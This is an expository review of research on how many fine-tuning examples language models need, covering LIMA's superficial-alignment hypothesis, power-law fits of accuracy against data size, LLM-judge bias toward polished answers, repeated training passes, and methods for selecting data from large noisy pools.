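Llama 3 8B got 14.7% of test mathematics problems right when trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% when trained instead on 1,000 mathematics problems. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's responses 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's only 0.24% of the time. If judges can so consistently prefer a well-presented wrong answer, chat comparisons are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they appear.

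Lambert agrees that base models contain a lot of unused ability. The Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its OLMoE model from 35 to 48 almost entirely by improving post-training. But Lambert objects to calling such changes superficial. A few thousand examples can raise scores on chat evaluations without improving harder skills. Developers now use a large and growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning.

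But compute is a poor measure of how much a model has to change. The 13-parameter result suggests that a long reinforcement learning run can end in a tiny update. The run is still needed to find that update, so Lambert's point holds for anyone planning the training.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the superficial part. They froze all of base Llama 2 except its output layer, which converts the model's internal state into token probabilities, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version. Training this layer can change which words the model prefers, but not how it combines information from earlier tokens. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter version.

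| Version | Mathematics correct | Truthful and informative | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| With the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 7% |
| Trained on LIMA | 5.8% | 42% | 84% |
| With a new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |

Across this model and a larger one, the new output layer gave all of the chat version's improvement in safety, 78% in truthfulness and 58% in mathematics. Training on LIMA made the 7-billion-parameter base model less safe, so LIMA's 13 examples of refusals were too few here.

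In one problem, a customer buys pastries costing $204, $160 and $330. The model with the new output layer set out the steps neatly and got all three amounts right, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also improves reasoning and the use of context, which a change of style can't do.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that an output layer is a poor test of what is superficial. In Llama 2 7B, that layer has about 131 million parameters, or 262 MB at 16 bits each. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than their best alternatives. They also see no reason to count knowledge as already present only if a single layer can extract it.

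They reply to Raghavendra and Lambert that the hypothesis must include a target score. A short program may reach a good score even if a perfect score would take far more information. For example, Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on school mathematics with a program of about 151 kB, and much longer programs hardly improved that score.

This makes the hypothesis clearer but also harder to refute. The team declines to say how short the program or how high the score must be, because it sees no principled cutoff. It also accepts the finding that a few examples don't saturate performance on many tasks. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether that finding contradicts the hypothesis. LIMA's original wording, that a small set could "sufficiently tune" a model, doesn't settle this.

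The two sides hardly disagree about fixed formats. The critics' own experiments show that a base model learns a layout quickly, although neither side tested for failure rates as low as one in a thousand. It is less clear whether a few examples can teach a model to follow stated constraints, because the best IFEval scores came from small changes that took many examples to find.

Neither side tested multi-turn behaviour in these experiments. The best evidence that base models already have some multi-turn ability comes from tests by Zhao and colleagues, in which single-turn training improved second answers. But SFT's limited success with requests split across several turns suggests that an ability can be present and still be hard to bring out with examples.

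### How the starting model changes the count

Stronger base models generally seem to need less help. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95% of their best score. Zhao and colleagues found that lower-quality training data reduced Llama 3.1 8B's performance much less than Mistral 7B's, and they think Llama's better pretraining may be the reason.

Some recent base models are also trained on instructions before fine-tuning begins. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of models with 1.9 billion parameters, compares two versions of one partly trained model. One version finished pretraining on ordinary text, and the other on a mix containing 7% instruction data. The instruction data raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 43.8 to 51.2, and accuracy on school mathematics from 12.8% to 28.9%. It lowered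 the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, from 63.2 to 57.8.

*FineInstructions* (2026) describes pretraining on instructions at a much larger scale. Its pipeline turns ordinary documents into about three question-answer pairs per document and labels each part with a simple template. The larger of its two datasets has about 300 billion tokens, 400,000 times as many as LIMA. A model pretrained this way should have little left to learn about answering a single question.

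However, instruction data in pretraining can't be the whole explanation for why so few examples are enough. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo 7B because its developers hadn't deliberately added any such data, and it behaved much like Llama 2. Ordinary web pages still contain many questions and answers. Pretraining on instructions may also do more than reduce the number of examples needed later. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) cites earlier work in which models pretrained with instructions still outperformed ordinary ones after both were instruction-tuned.

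These studies measure benchmark scores, so they don't show how far instruction data in pretraining reduces the number of fine-tuning examples needed. A direct test would take two base models that differ only in their instruction data, train each on 0, 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 examples, and compare their failure rates. The released Index models include versions with and without instruction data, so they would be a good place to start. The reduction would probably be largest for turn-taking and general assistant style, which instruction datasets demonstrate constantly, and smaller for a company's own record layout, which the model is unlikely to have seen in pretraining.

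## What further examples add

Whether a developer with a thousand good examples should collect more depends on how they score the model. Suppose that after 100 examples, a model uses the right layout in 98% of its answers and 36% of its answers are correct. After 7,500 examples, those figures are 99% and 62%. A developer who checked only the layout would conclude that 100 examples were enough and miss the 26-point rise in accuracy.

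The accuracies in this example are close to real ones. In the experiments on school mathematics, format errors levelled off after 100 examples while accuracy kept rising. This difference between format and accuracy may be one reason LIMA's grades stayed flat when the data increased 16-fold.

### A power law for accuracy

To describe how fast the score $P$ rises with the number of examples $D$, Raghavendra and colleagues fitted a power law:

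$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

Here $a$ is the score that the curve gives for a single example, and $b$ sets how quickly further examples lose value. Ten times the data multiplies the score by $10^{1/b}$. If $b$ is 10, that factor is 1.26, so a score of 40 becomes 50. If $b$ is 4, the factor is 1.78, and 40 becomes 71. The fitted values of $b$ run from 4.97 to 23.43, so none of the real curves was as steep as the second example. These are the fits for Llama 3 8B:

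| Task | $a$ | $b$ | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 19.47 | 7.66 | × 1.35 |
| Two-fact questions | 11.54 | 7.77 | × 1.34 |
| Stated constraints, trained on Conifer | 31.06 | 11.90 | × 1.21 |
| Stated constraints, trained on Dolly | 30.94 | 21.12 | × 1.12 |
| Code | 27.14 | 23.43 | × 1.10 |

On the mathematics curve, the score is 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500. Another 100 examples would add 3.4 points to the score at 100 examples, 0.6 points at 1,000 and 0.1 points at 7,500. Doubling the score requires $2^b$ times the data, which is about 200 times for mathematics and more than 11 million times for code.

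The formula has to fail as scores approach 100%, because a power law never levels off. For Llama 3 70B, the mathematics curve rises from 53% at 100 examples to 86% at 7,500, and it would reach 111% at 75,000. The formula also gives a score of zero for a model with no training examples, although base models can solve some of these problems.

Even within the range the team tested, the curves are only a rough guide. Each rests on a handful of dataset sizes. At 1,000 examples, the mathematics curve gives 48% and the team measured 46.5%, but the curve for two-fact questions gives 28% and the team measured 36%, on a test of only 100 questions. The fit was least regular for instruction following. The paper reports two fits of Llama 3 8B's results on Conifer, in different charts, with $b$ values of 11.90 and 13.52.

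A power law with values of $b$ this large is also hard to tell apart from a curve that rises with the logarithm of $D$. The experiments are good evidence that scores keep rising, more and more slowly, over the first several thousand examples, but much weaker evidence for this formula. I wouldn't use the formula to predict the effect of a million examples.

### Judges and answer keys

GPT-4o's preferences and the accuracy results conflict most in the comparison between a model trained on 1,000 LIMA examples and one trained on 1,000 examples of the task itself. On school mathematics, GPT-4o hardly ever preferred the model trained on the task, although that model got 46.5% of problems right and the LIMA model only 14.7%.

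The mathematics model's accuracy was 31.8 percentage points higher than the LIMA model's, so it must have been right where the LIMA model was wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. A judge that went by correctness would have given it at least that share of wins. But the mathematics model had learned a terse layout, and LIMA's answers look much more like those of a helpful assistant.

On two-fact questions, the judge preferred the model that gave more correct answers. The LIMA model got 21% right and won 20% of the comparisons, while the model trained on the task got 36% right and won 57%. The layout for this task used ordinary phrases such as "The final answer is", which may be why the judge didn't penalize it. Ranking two training sets by win rate can therefore give the right order on one task and the wrong order on another.

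In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with two much larger sets, of 59,300 and 56,200 examples. The larger sets consist mostly of short answers, including reading comprehension, summaries and mathematics. The team trained base models with 7 and 30 billion parameters and scored them on 34 benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice. They also had GPT-4 choose between pairs of responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

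On the benchmarks, the models trained on LIMA did better than the base models but worse than those trained on the larger sets. They did worse because LIMA lacked examples of the kinds of task in the benchmarks, not because it was smaller. For the smaller model, a random 5,000 examples from the first large set did as well as all 59,300, and for the larger model, a random 1,000 from the second did as well as all 56,200.

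GPT-4's preferences were the opposite. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model to one of the same size trained only on LIMA.

| Training set | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset of the large set | 40.9% | 20.5% |
| Full large set | 45.3% | 39.3% |
| LIMA plus the random subset | 65.1% | 46.7% |

In the first two results for the 30B model, the last 55,000 examples added nothing on the benchmarks but nearly doubled the share of wins with GPT-4 as the judge. Further examples can therefore improve a model on one measure after they have stopped helping on another. Jha and colleagues conclude that the composition of a dataset matters more than its size, and most of their results support that, but a developer who cared about open-ended answers would have been wrong to stop at the random 1,000.

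Mixing the two kinds of data worked well on both measures. On the benchmarks, the 30B model trained on 2,000 mixed examples scored close to the one trained on the full 56,200. In GPT-4's comparisons, which have a margin of error of about six points, it was roughly level with the one trained on LIMA. The 7B model trained on 6,000 mixed examples clearly beat the one trained on LIMA alone. One likely reason is that LIMA's 1,000 examples were too few for a model of that size, since LIMA's team found training at 7 billion parameters more stable with at least 2,000.

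The team trained each model only once, and GPT-4 may have favoured the LIMA models because their answers were longer and used bullet points. GPT-4 favoured these models even on test prompts from the second large set.

### General ability, mathematics and code

Differences in scoring also affect the best-known study of how different skills grow with data. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA base models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on worked mathematics solutions, coding instructions, and ShareGPT, a collection of about 86,000 conversations between users and chatbots. The amount of data ranged from 1/256 of each source to all of it.

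General ability, measured on the two-turn questions of MT-Bench, appeared with roughly 1,000 conversations and improved only slowly after that. Mathematical ability kept improving up to the full dataset at every model size. Coding ability improved less regularly than the paper's abstract suggests. It rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data at 33 billion parameters but irregularly in the two smaller models, perhaps because the coding instructions didn't resemble the test problems.

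ShareGPT is closer to a noisy pool than to a curated set, so the early levelling-off suggests that a model can learn the basics of conversation from about a thousand examples even if nobody wrote or edited them for training. However, GPT-4 scores the MT-Bench responses, while mathematics and code answers can be checked, so some of the difference between the curves may come from the scoring.

The sources also interfered with one another. These are the 33-billion-parameter model's scores after training on the full sets:

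| Training data | Mathematics | Code | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 26.1% | 24.3% | 6.63 |
| Mathematics only | 57.9% | 15.5% | 3.18 |
| Code only | 6.1% | 26.8% | 4.18 |
| All three mixed | 56.7% | 18.9% | 6.07 |
| Two stages | 56.4% | 25.0% | 6.73 |

Mixing all the data lowered the code and conversation scores compared with training on either source alone. With only 1/256 of each source, mixing generally helped. The last row shows a method that Dong and colleagues designed to avoid the conflict. They trained first on all the mathematics and code, then on the conversations with 1/256 of the mathematics and code mixed back in. A few examples can evidently preserve a skill that took many to teach, since the mathematics score was 44.2% when they left out that 1/256.

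### Newer curves

The models in that study are old, but newer models' gains on single tasks also slow as examples are added. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), Hossain and Karmaker had models compare two accounts of the same event and list, in JSON, the clauses that agree, the clauses that conflict and those found in only one account. They then trained Qwen3 8B on 10% to 100% of 16,916 examples.

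Training on a quarter of the data, about 4,200 examples, raised the score for finding agreements from 40.7 to 57.8, and training on the full set raised it to 60.0. The score for finding conflicts rose from 18.5 to 47.9 with a quarter of the data and to 50.8 with all of it. In both cases, the first quarter gave about nine tenths of the improvement, and the other 12,700 examples gave the rest. Improvement slowed early for a task that requires careful reading, but it still took thousands of examples to reach that point, while a few dozen can teach a JSON layout.

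Accuracy doesn't always rise steadily with more examples, either. In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), a multimodal model trained to answer questions about physical fields had an adjusted accuracy of 4.1 with 900 examples, 45.9 with 2,250 and 47.7 with 4,500. A team that stopped at 900 would probably have decided that training didn't work. The examples covered 18 kinds of task equally, so the set of 900 had only 50 of each. Smaller sets may also have given the model fewer training updates.

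The last doubling of the data raised accuracy on the 18 kinds of task from 52.6 to 58.2, but lowered it from 25.8 to 16.2 on kinds left out of training. The overall score rose by less than two points, which hid both changes.

On long multi-turn tasks, models can keep improving with many more examples. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes agents that fix software problems over about a hundred turns, reading files, running code and reacting to the results. Training on up to 60,000 examples raised the share of problems solved from 6.2% to 57.8%, and the gains began to flatten only after 48,000. The average number of turns also fell, from about 115 to 94. LIMA's 30 dialogues taught a model to answer follow-up questions, a much easier multi-turn skill.

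### More examples of the same kind

One explanation for these curves is that similar examples teach much the same thing. Suppose a dataset contains 500 requests to make an email more polite. Once the model has learned from the most instructive few, the rest add little, but the first request to turn an email into a table may still teach it something.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, turned this idea into two measurements. They placed two million instructions on a map where similar ones lie close together, and divided the map into a 500-by-500 grid. A training set's coverage is the number of squares it occupies. An example's depth is roughly how much training lowers its loss per token, multiplied by the number of skills it requires. They ranked each example by depth only among nearby examples, because otherwise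 creative writing would score higher than mathematics just because its loss is higher.

They then trained Llama 3 8B on 36 sets of 20,000 examples with different coverage and depth, and fitted the loss $L$ on held-out examples:

$$\log L = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{depth}) + \beta_2 \log(\text{coverage})$$

The two measurements explained more than 70% of the variation in loss. Since every set was the same size, the number of examples can't account for any of it. This supports the advice to collect new kinds of request before collecting more of the same kind. But the held-out examples came from the same two million instructions, so a set with wider coverage was also a closer match to the test. Wider coverage would probably help less for a developer who needs only one task and one layout.

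### Repeating examples or adding new ones

A developer can also train on the same examples again, which takes computing time but no new writing. Kopiczko and colleagues earlier found that, for long reasoning answers and an equal number of updates, models trained with many passes over a small set scored higher than models trained with one pass over 51,200 examples. Even 128 passes over 400 examples led to scores 12 to 26 points higher, depending on the benchmark.

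Much of the gain came from learning to finish answers, as the paper's results on graduate-level science questions show:

| Examples and passes | Answers finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200, once | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 12,800, 4 times | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 3,200, 16 times | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Accuracy tripled overall but hardly changed among the answers that the model finished, so the model learned something closer to a format than to a new ability. The last column may hide some improvement in reasoning, because the questions that the first model finished were probably easier. Still, training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that the model was learning the format of a solution.

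New examples helped too, if they were good. With 16 passes in each case, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5% when an 8-billion-parameter model had written the solutions, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% when a 0.6-billion-parameter model had written them. Repetition also had limits. Qwen3 4B averaged 29.1% after eight passes over 6,400 examples but 12.4% after 128 passes over 400.

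O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite on datasets of real tasks from four companies. Replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with passes over 10,000 lowered the held-out loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 lowered it in all 18 comparisons, by another 5.9%. Loss was usually lowest after about two passes, regardless of the number of examples.

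The conflict is smaller than it looks, because this comparison relies on loss. When O'Neill and colleagues kept the number of passes fixed, models with lower loss tended to do better work. When they increased the number of passes from two to eight, loss rose by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, but the judged quality of the work held steady or improved. Loss is therefore least reliable for deciding whether to repeat old examples or add new ones. The team scored the work directly in the larger runs, but on only 50 examples per model, and those scores were noisy.

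Their results show that repetition can damage other skills, which is a better reason to limit it. One 8-billion-parameter model, trained on customer support, scored 73% on IFEval after two passes and 34% after eight. In the runs with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, the score fell between the first and fourth pass in 10 of 12 cases, by 15 points on average. Kopiczko and colleagues found less forgetting with repetition than with new data, but they tested knowledge rather than the ability to follow stated constraints, and their training data included instruction-following examples.

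The two teams also started with different kinds of models. Kopiczko and colleagues used base models, which still had to learn how to end a long answer. The other study used 8-billion-parameter models that already scored about 78% on IFEval, so repeated practice in answering could help them less and harm them more.

The right number of passes over the data varies by project. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), models could train on their fine-tuning data 64 times before overfitting, compared with about twice in the company tasks. A developer teaching a base model one layout can reasonably start with many passes over a small set. With an existing assistant, it makes more sense to start with one or two passes and check the IFEval score before adding more.

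### Why open recipes still use so many examples

A thousand examples may be enough to teach a model to converse, but the developers of open models use about a thousand times as many. Tülu 3's SFT stage used about a million examples and Olmo 3's more than two million. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 used 939,000 examples for SFT, 378,000 for preference tuning and 29,900 for reinforcement learning.

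Further examples help largely because these models have to do many things. If a developer wants an assistant to have 200 skills and each takes 5,000 examples, the total is a million, even if each skill stops improving early. Skills overlap, which lowers the total, but Dong and colleagues found that they also interfere with each other.

*Puro-2B* (2026) shows the range of skills in a smaller mixture of 264,612 conversations, built from Tülu 3's sources. By response tokens, 45% of the mixture is general material, including real users' chats, tables and scientific text. Mathematics makes up 25%, and code, instruction following and safety make up 10% each. These proportions are the project's own and don't describe Tülu 3. The safety part contains 8.2 million tokens, about 11 times as many as all of LIMA.

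For its non-reasoning assistant, the *Olmo 3* (2025) team added data on function calling (writing commands for other software), instruction following and science, along with more prompts from real chats. Teaching a model to answer politely in paragraphs does little to improve most of these skills. The team also started the assistant's SFT from a model that had already gone through SFT on reasoning, and found that this improved the assistant significantly. The assistant's example count therefore leaves out some of the training it benefited from.

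These large mixtures are also partly curated. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the team generally kept existing responses only if a person or a leading model had written them, and used GPT-4o to replace those from weaker models. Olmo 3's developers likewise replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. The Tülu 3 team also tested different mixtures to balance the skills, and compared Llama 3.1 8B trained on the Tülu 2 mixture with versions trained on an intermediate and a final Tülu 3 mixture.

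Cost also affects how many examples are worth adding. If a model writes the responses, another 100,000 examples may be worth having for a gain of a point or two, but that gain would not justify writing 100,000 answers by hand. A recipe's large size is therefore weak evidence that it needs every example. Olmo 3's developers used a base of 100,000 examples for their data-mixing experiments, about a twentieth of the two million in the full SFT data.

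## When filtering a large noisy dataset beats using all of it

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tülu 3's developers trained on about 939,000 examples drawn from datasets containing about 4.8 million. With a pool that large, a developer can train on all of it, cut it down at random, or score every example and keep the best. If the best-scoring examples produce a better model than a random subset of the same size, the scores contain useful information, but training on the full pool may still produce a better model than either.

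### What noise teaches

SFT raises the probability of whatever responses are in the training set, so it reinforces wrong answers as much as right ones. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) found many incorrect or irrelevant responses in Alpaca, the 52,002 machine-written examples that LIMA's team used for comparison. Training on these responses can teach a model false facts, and may also teach it to stray from the question.

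Inconsistent style does more damage to format. Suppose 95% of the responses in a training set are in JSON and 5% are in sentences, with nothing in the prompts to explain the difference. The loss is lowest when the model gives the two layouts those same probabilities. If responses are then sampled at those probabilities, one in twenty will have the wrong layout, and training on more examples from the same pool won't fix that.

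Correct and consistent examples can still be a problem if one kind crowds out the others. Ivison and colleagues also rebuilt the pool behind Tülu 2, an earlier open recipe. About 71% of its 5.8 million examples come from Open Orca, a set of machine-written answers to research tasks, while LIMA contributes 1,030. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 7,070 examples from Open Orca and two from LIMA.

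### Filters that score each example

The simplest way to filter a dataset is to have a strong model grade every response. In 2023, Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the accuracy of each Alpaca response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. They trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on this subset, using the same settings and number of epochs as for the full set.

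On all four sets of test prompts, GPT-4 rated the filtered models' answers above those of models trained on all of Alpaca. It also rated them above the answers of models trained on 9,000 random examples. When people compared answers from the larger models, the filtered model won on 63 of 160 prompts, tied on 64 and lost on 33. The full-data model was trained for more than five times as many updates, so the extra examples seem to have made it worse, at least by this measure.

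The results depended on the threshold. A threshold of 4.0 kept about 39,000 examples, and the model trained on them beat the full-data model on only two of the four test sets. Using more of the 9,229 selected examples did help, since random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 did worse than the full selection. About 6,000 were needed to match full Alpaca.

In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) noticed that ChatGPT gives most examples similar grades when it grades them one at a time. Their method, DEITA, gets finer distinctions by having ChatGPT compare versions of the same example. ChatGPT rewrites an instruction five times, making it more complex each time, and then ranks all six versions together. A request for a poem about rain might become a request for a sonnet about rain that never uses the word "water". The team also had ChatGPT improve responses step by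 step and rank the versions, and trained two small models to predict the complexity and quality scores.

DEITA multiplies the two scores, ranks the examples by the result, and goes down the list, skipping any example too similar to one it has already kept. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 6,000 examples selected this way from a pool of 300,000 fairly good ones scored 6.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 when trained on 6,000 random ones. Training on 3,000 selected examples worked as well as training on the whole pool. As the team selected more examples, the score rose and then fell, which suggests that the lower-ranked examples made the model worse.

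A third filter doesn't need a stronger model to act as grader. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which measures how little the question $Q$ helps a model to predict the answer $A$:

$$\text{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(A \mid Q)}{\mathcal{L}(A)}$$

The numerator is the usual loss on the answer, and the denominator is the loss on the same answer without the question. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the loss with the question was 1.073. Suppose that without it, the model gives "Paris", the full stop and the end marker probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.1. The average loss is then 3.301, and

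$$\text{IFD} = \frac{1.073}{3.301} \approx 0.33$$

Li and colleagues score each example by dividing the model's loss on the answer when it is given the question by its loss on the answer alone. An example whose question removes two thirds of the loss scores one third and ranks low, because the model can already use the question to predict the answer. If the score is above 1, the question makes the answer harder to predict, and they discard the example as mismatched. They keep the highest-scoring of the rest. They calculate the scores with a model trained for one epoch on 1,000 varied examples.

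(*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* puts perplexities in the formula instead of losses. The same example then scores 0.11, so IFD values from different papers aren't always comparable.)

A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca by IFD beat one trained on the full set in GPT-4's comparisons. Human judges also preferred it, with 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses. For WizardLM, a better dataset of 70,000 examples, human judges rated a model trained on the top 10% close to even with one trained on the full set, with 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses.

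IFD's weakness is that a high score can mean either that the task is hard or that the answer is vague or only half relevant. The cutoff at 1 removes only the worst of these answers. Liu and colleagues tested several filters on their good pool and on a noisier pool of 100,000 examples that included Alpaca, choosing 6,000 examples each time. The table shows the MT-Bench scores.

| Examples chosen | Better pool | Noisier pool |
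|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Highest DEITA quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |

Quality scoring gained 0.35 points over random selection in the better pool and 0.74 in the noisier one. The larger gain makes sense because the noisier pool has more bad examples to remove. Selecting by IFD did no harm in the better pool but did very badly in the noisier one. Selecting by perplexity did badly in both because the highest-perplexity examples mostly had very short responses.

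In the noisier pool (third row), choosing the longest responses worked almost as well as using the trained quality scorer, which weakens the case for elaborate filters more than any other result in the table. GPT-4 graded the answers, and its tendency to score detailed answers higher may have helped both methods. LIMA's comparison of filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers has the same problem.

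### Choosing examples that resemble a target

The filters so far look for good examples in general. If the developer knows what the model is for, a filter can look for examples that resemble that use. Ivison and colleagues' method, RDS+, starts from a small set of target examples, such as eight school mathematics problems with solutions. It runs each target and each candidate through a language model and summarises the model's internal states as one vector:

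$$\mathbf{e} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i \mathbf{h}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the last layer's state at token $i$, and $L$ is the number of tokens. In a four-token example, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because their states can include information from all earlier tokens. RDS+ then computes the cosine similarity between each candidate's vector and each target's.

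The selection is round-robin. The method picks the candidate most similar to the first target, then the remaining candidate most similar to the second, and keeps cycling through the targets until it reaches the selection budget (the number of examples it may keep). With eight targets and a budget of 10,000, it picks 1,250 examples for each, so an unusual target gets as many as any other.

The team used nine methods to choose 10,000 examples from 200,000. They repeated the experiment on the full Tülu 2 pool of 5.8 million examples with only eight of the methods, since the ninth needed too much computation. They trained Llama 2 7B on the selected sets and averaged its scores on seven tests, including mathematics, code, reading comprehension and chat.

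| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across source datasets | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

A larger pool helped RDS+ because it contained closer matches to the targets. It hurt IFD, perhaps because the selection became more extreme. A budget of 10,000 keeps one example in 20 from the smaller pool but one in 582 from the larger, and the very highest scorers probably include many examples that the metric scored too high.

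IFD also did well on chat, which its average doesn't show. Its selection from the full pool scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 29.0 for balanced random selection, but 46.6 on reading comprehension, compared with 78.0. IFD had picked many chatbot conversations, which helped little with tasks other than chat.

Unlike the other methods in the table, RDS+ had target examples for each test and a separate model trained for each one. Its average therefore reflects the value of knowing the target as much as the quality of the similarity measure.

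The method may also detect format. Comparing only the responses gave an average of 45.1, better than the 43.2 from comparing only the prompts, even though some responses were just the letter of a multiple-choice answer. A single letter shows the form the answer should take but contains almost no information about the subject.

### Why random subsets are hard to beat

The studies that introduced these filters usually tested them on one or two datasets. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) ran more than 60 configurations with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They applied ChatGPT grading, DEITA, IFD and a simple preference for long responses to four datasets, selecting 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples each time.

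DEITA was the only selection method that consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, and its lead shrank by nearly 15% when the number of selected examples rose from 5,000 to 10,000. On Dolly, which has 15,000 examples, IFD was the best method at 5,000 and the worst at 10,000, so a developer who chose a method by testing on the smaller subset would have picked the worst one for the larger.

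Diddee and Ippolito also removed every example that any of the filters had chosen and drew random subsets from the rest. Models trained on these subsets usually did worse than all the others. So the filters do find useful examples, but a random subset of the full dataset includes enough of them to give competitive results.

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six selection methods that don't need a stronger model, including IFD, on two much larger pools. OpenHermes has about a million examples, mostly machine-written, and the English part of WildChat has about 440,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Each method selected 10,000 examples, and the team repeated random selection five times. They also tried a simpler method, grouping similar examples and selecting by length within each group. The table shows average scores across tests of reasoning, mathematics,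 code, knowledge and following stated constraints.

| Model and pool | Random (mean of five) | Best of the six methods | Chosen by length | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | 58.1 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2 7B, WildChat | 59.2 | 60.5 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | 53.0 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildChat | 53.4 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 54.6 |

None of the six methods was significantly better than random selection in any of the four settings. The significance test used only a handful of benchmark scores, so it could easily have missed a gain of a point or two. But the second column overstates the methods' benefit, because it shows the best method for each pool, chosen after the results were known, and that method changes from pool to pool. The comparison left out DEITA and ChatGPT grading, which the team considered too expensive for pools of this size.

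*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) offers an explanation for why random selection does so well. The study used five measures of difficulty to select subsets of 1% to 75% of the examples for three multiple-choice tasks. It grouped the examples by similarity and compared each subset's spread across the groups with the full set's. The more the two differed, the lower the model's accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Random subsets always had the spread closest to the full set's.

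If you keep only the hardest examples, you tend to keep many versions of the same few problems. Pandia and colleagues then tried a method that ignores difficulty, dividing the data into as many groups as the budget allows and taking one example from each. On the three single tasks, this method did about as well as random selection. On the Tülu 3 mixture, which contains many kinds of task in unequal amounts, it beat every other method when the budget was a small percentage of the data.

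### Selecting hundreds of thousands of examples

Most developers want one model that can do many things, so Ivison and colleagues also used RDS+ to build a single training set for all seven tests. Each candidate gets a score for each task, equal to its similarity to the closest target, and the method cycles through the tasks, picking the highest-scoring remaining candidate for each. Averaging the seven scores instead lowered the result from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarity scores were generally higher for mathematics than for chat, so mathematics would have dominated the selection.

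The team chose 326,000 examples from the Tülu 2 pool, the same number as in Tülu 2's own mixture:

| Training set | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| IFD | 326,000 | 35.7 |
| Random | 326,000 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across source datasets | 326,000 | 47.5 |
| Tülu 2's own mixture | 326,000 | 49.5 |
| RDS+ | 326,000 | 50.9 |
| Whole pool | 5.8 million | 50.8 |

Balancing the sources raised the score by three points, almost half of RDS+'s advantage over plain random selection, without rating any examples. Much of the problem with this pool was evidently that it contained too much Open Orca. RDS+ matched the whole pool with about 6% of the data. It beat balanced random selection at every size tested, up to 2.5 million examples, and above a million it also beat the whole pool.

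The results on the Tülu 3 pool were closer. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 76.1 with 939,000 examples chosen by RDS+, 74.7 with a balanced random set and 73.3 with the official mixture. The official mixture includes about 100,000 examples from two safety datasets, and none of the seven tests measures safety, so its lower score doesn't mean that Tülu 3's developers would have done better to choose at random.

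### Newer measures of a useful example

Two 2026 studies looked for simpler or more direct signs that an example is worth training on. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four measures, including the total length of an example and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. The best predictor was the response ratio:

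$$\text{response ratio} = \frac{\text{tokens in the response}}{\text{tokens in the prompt}}$$

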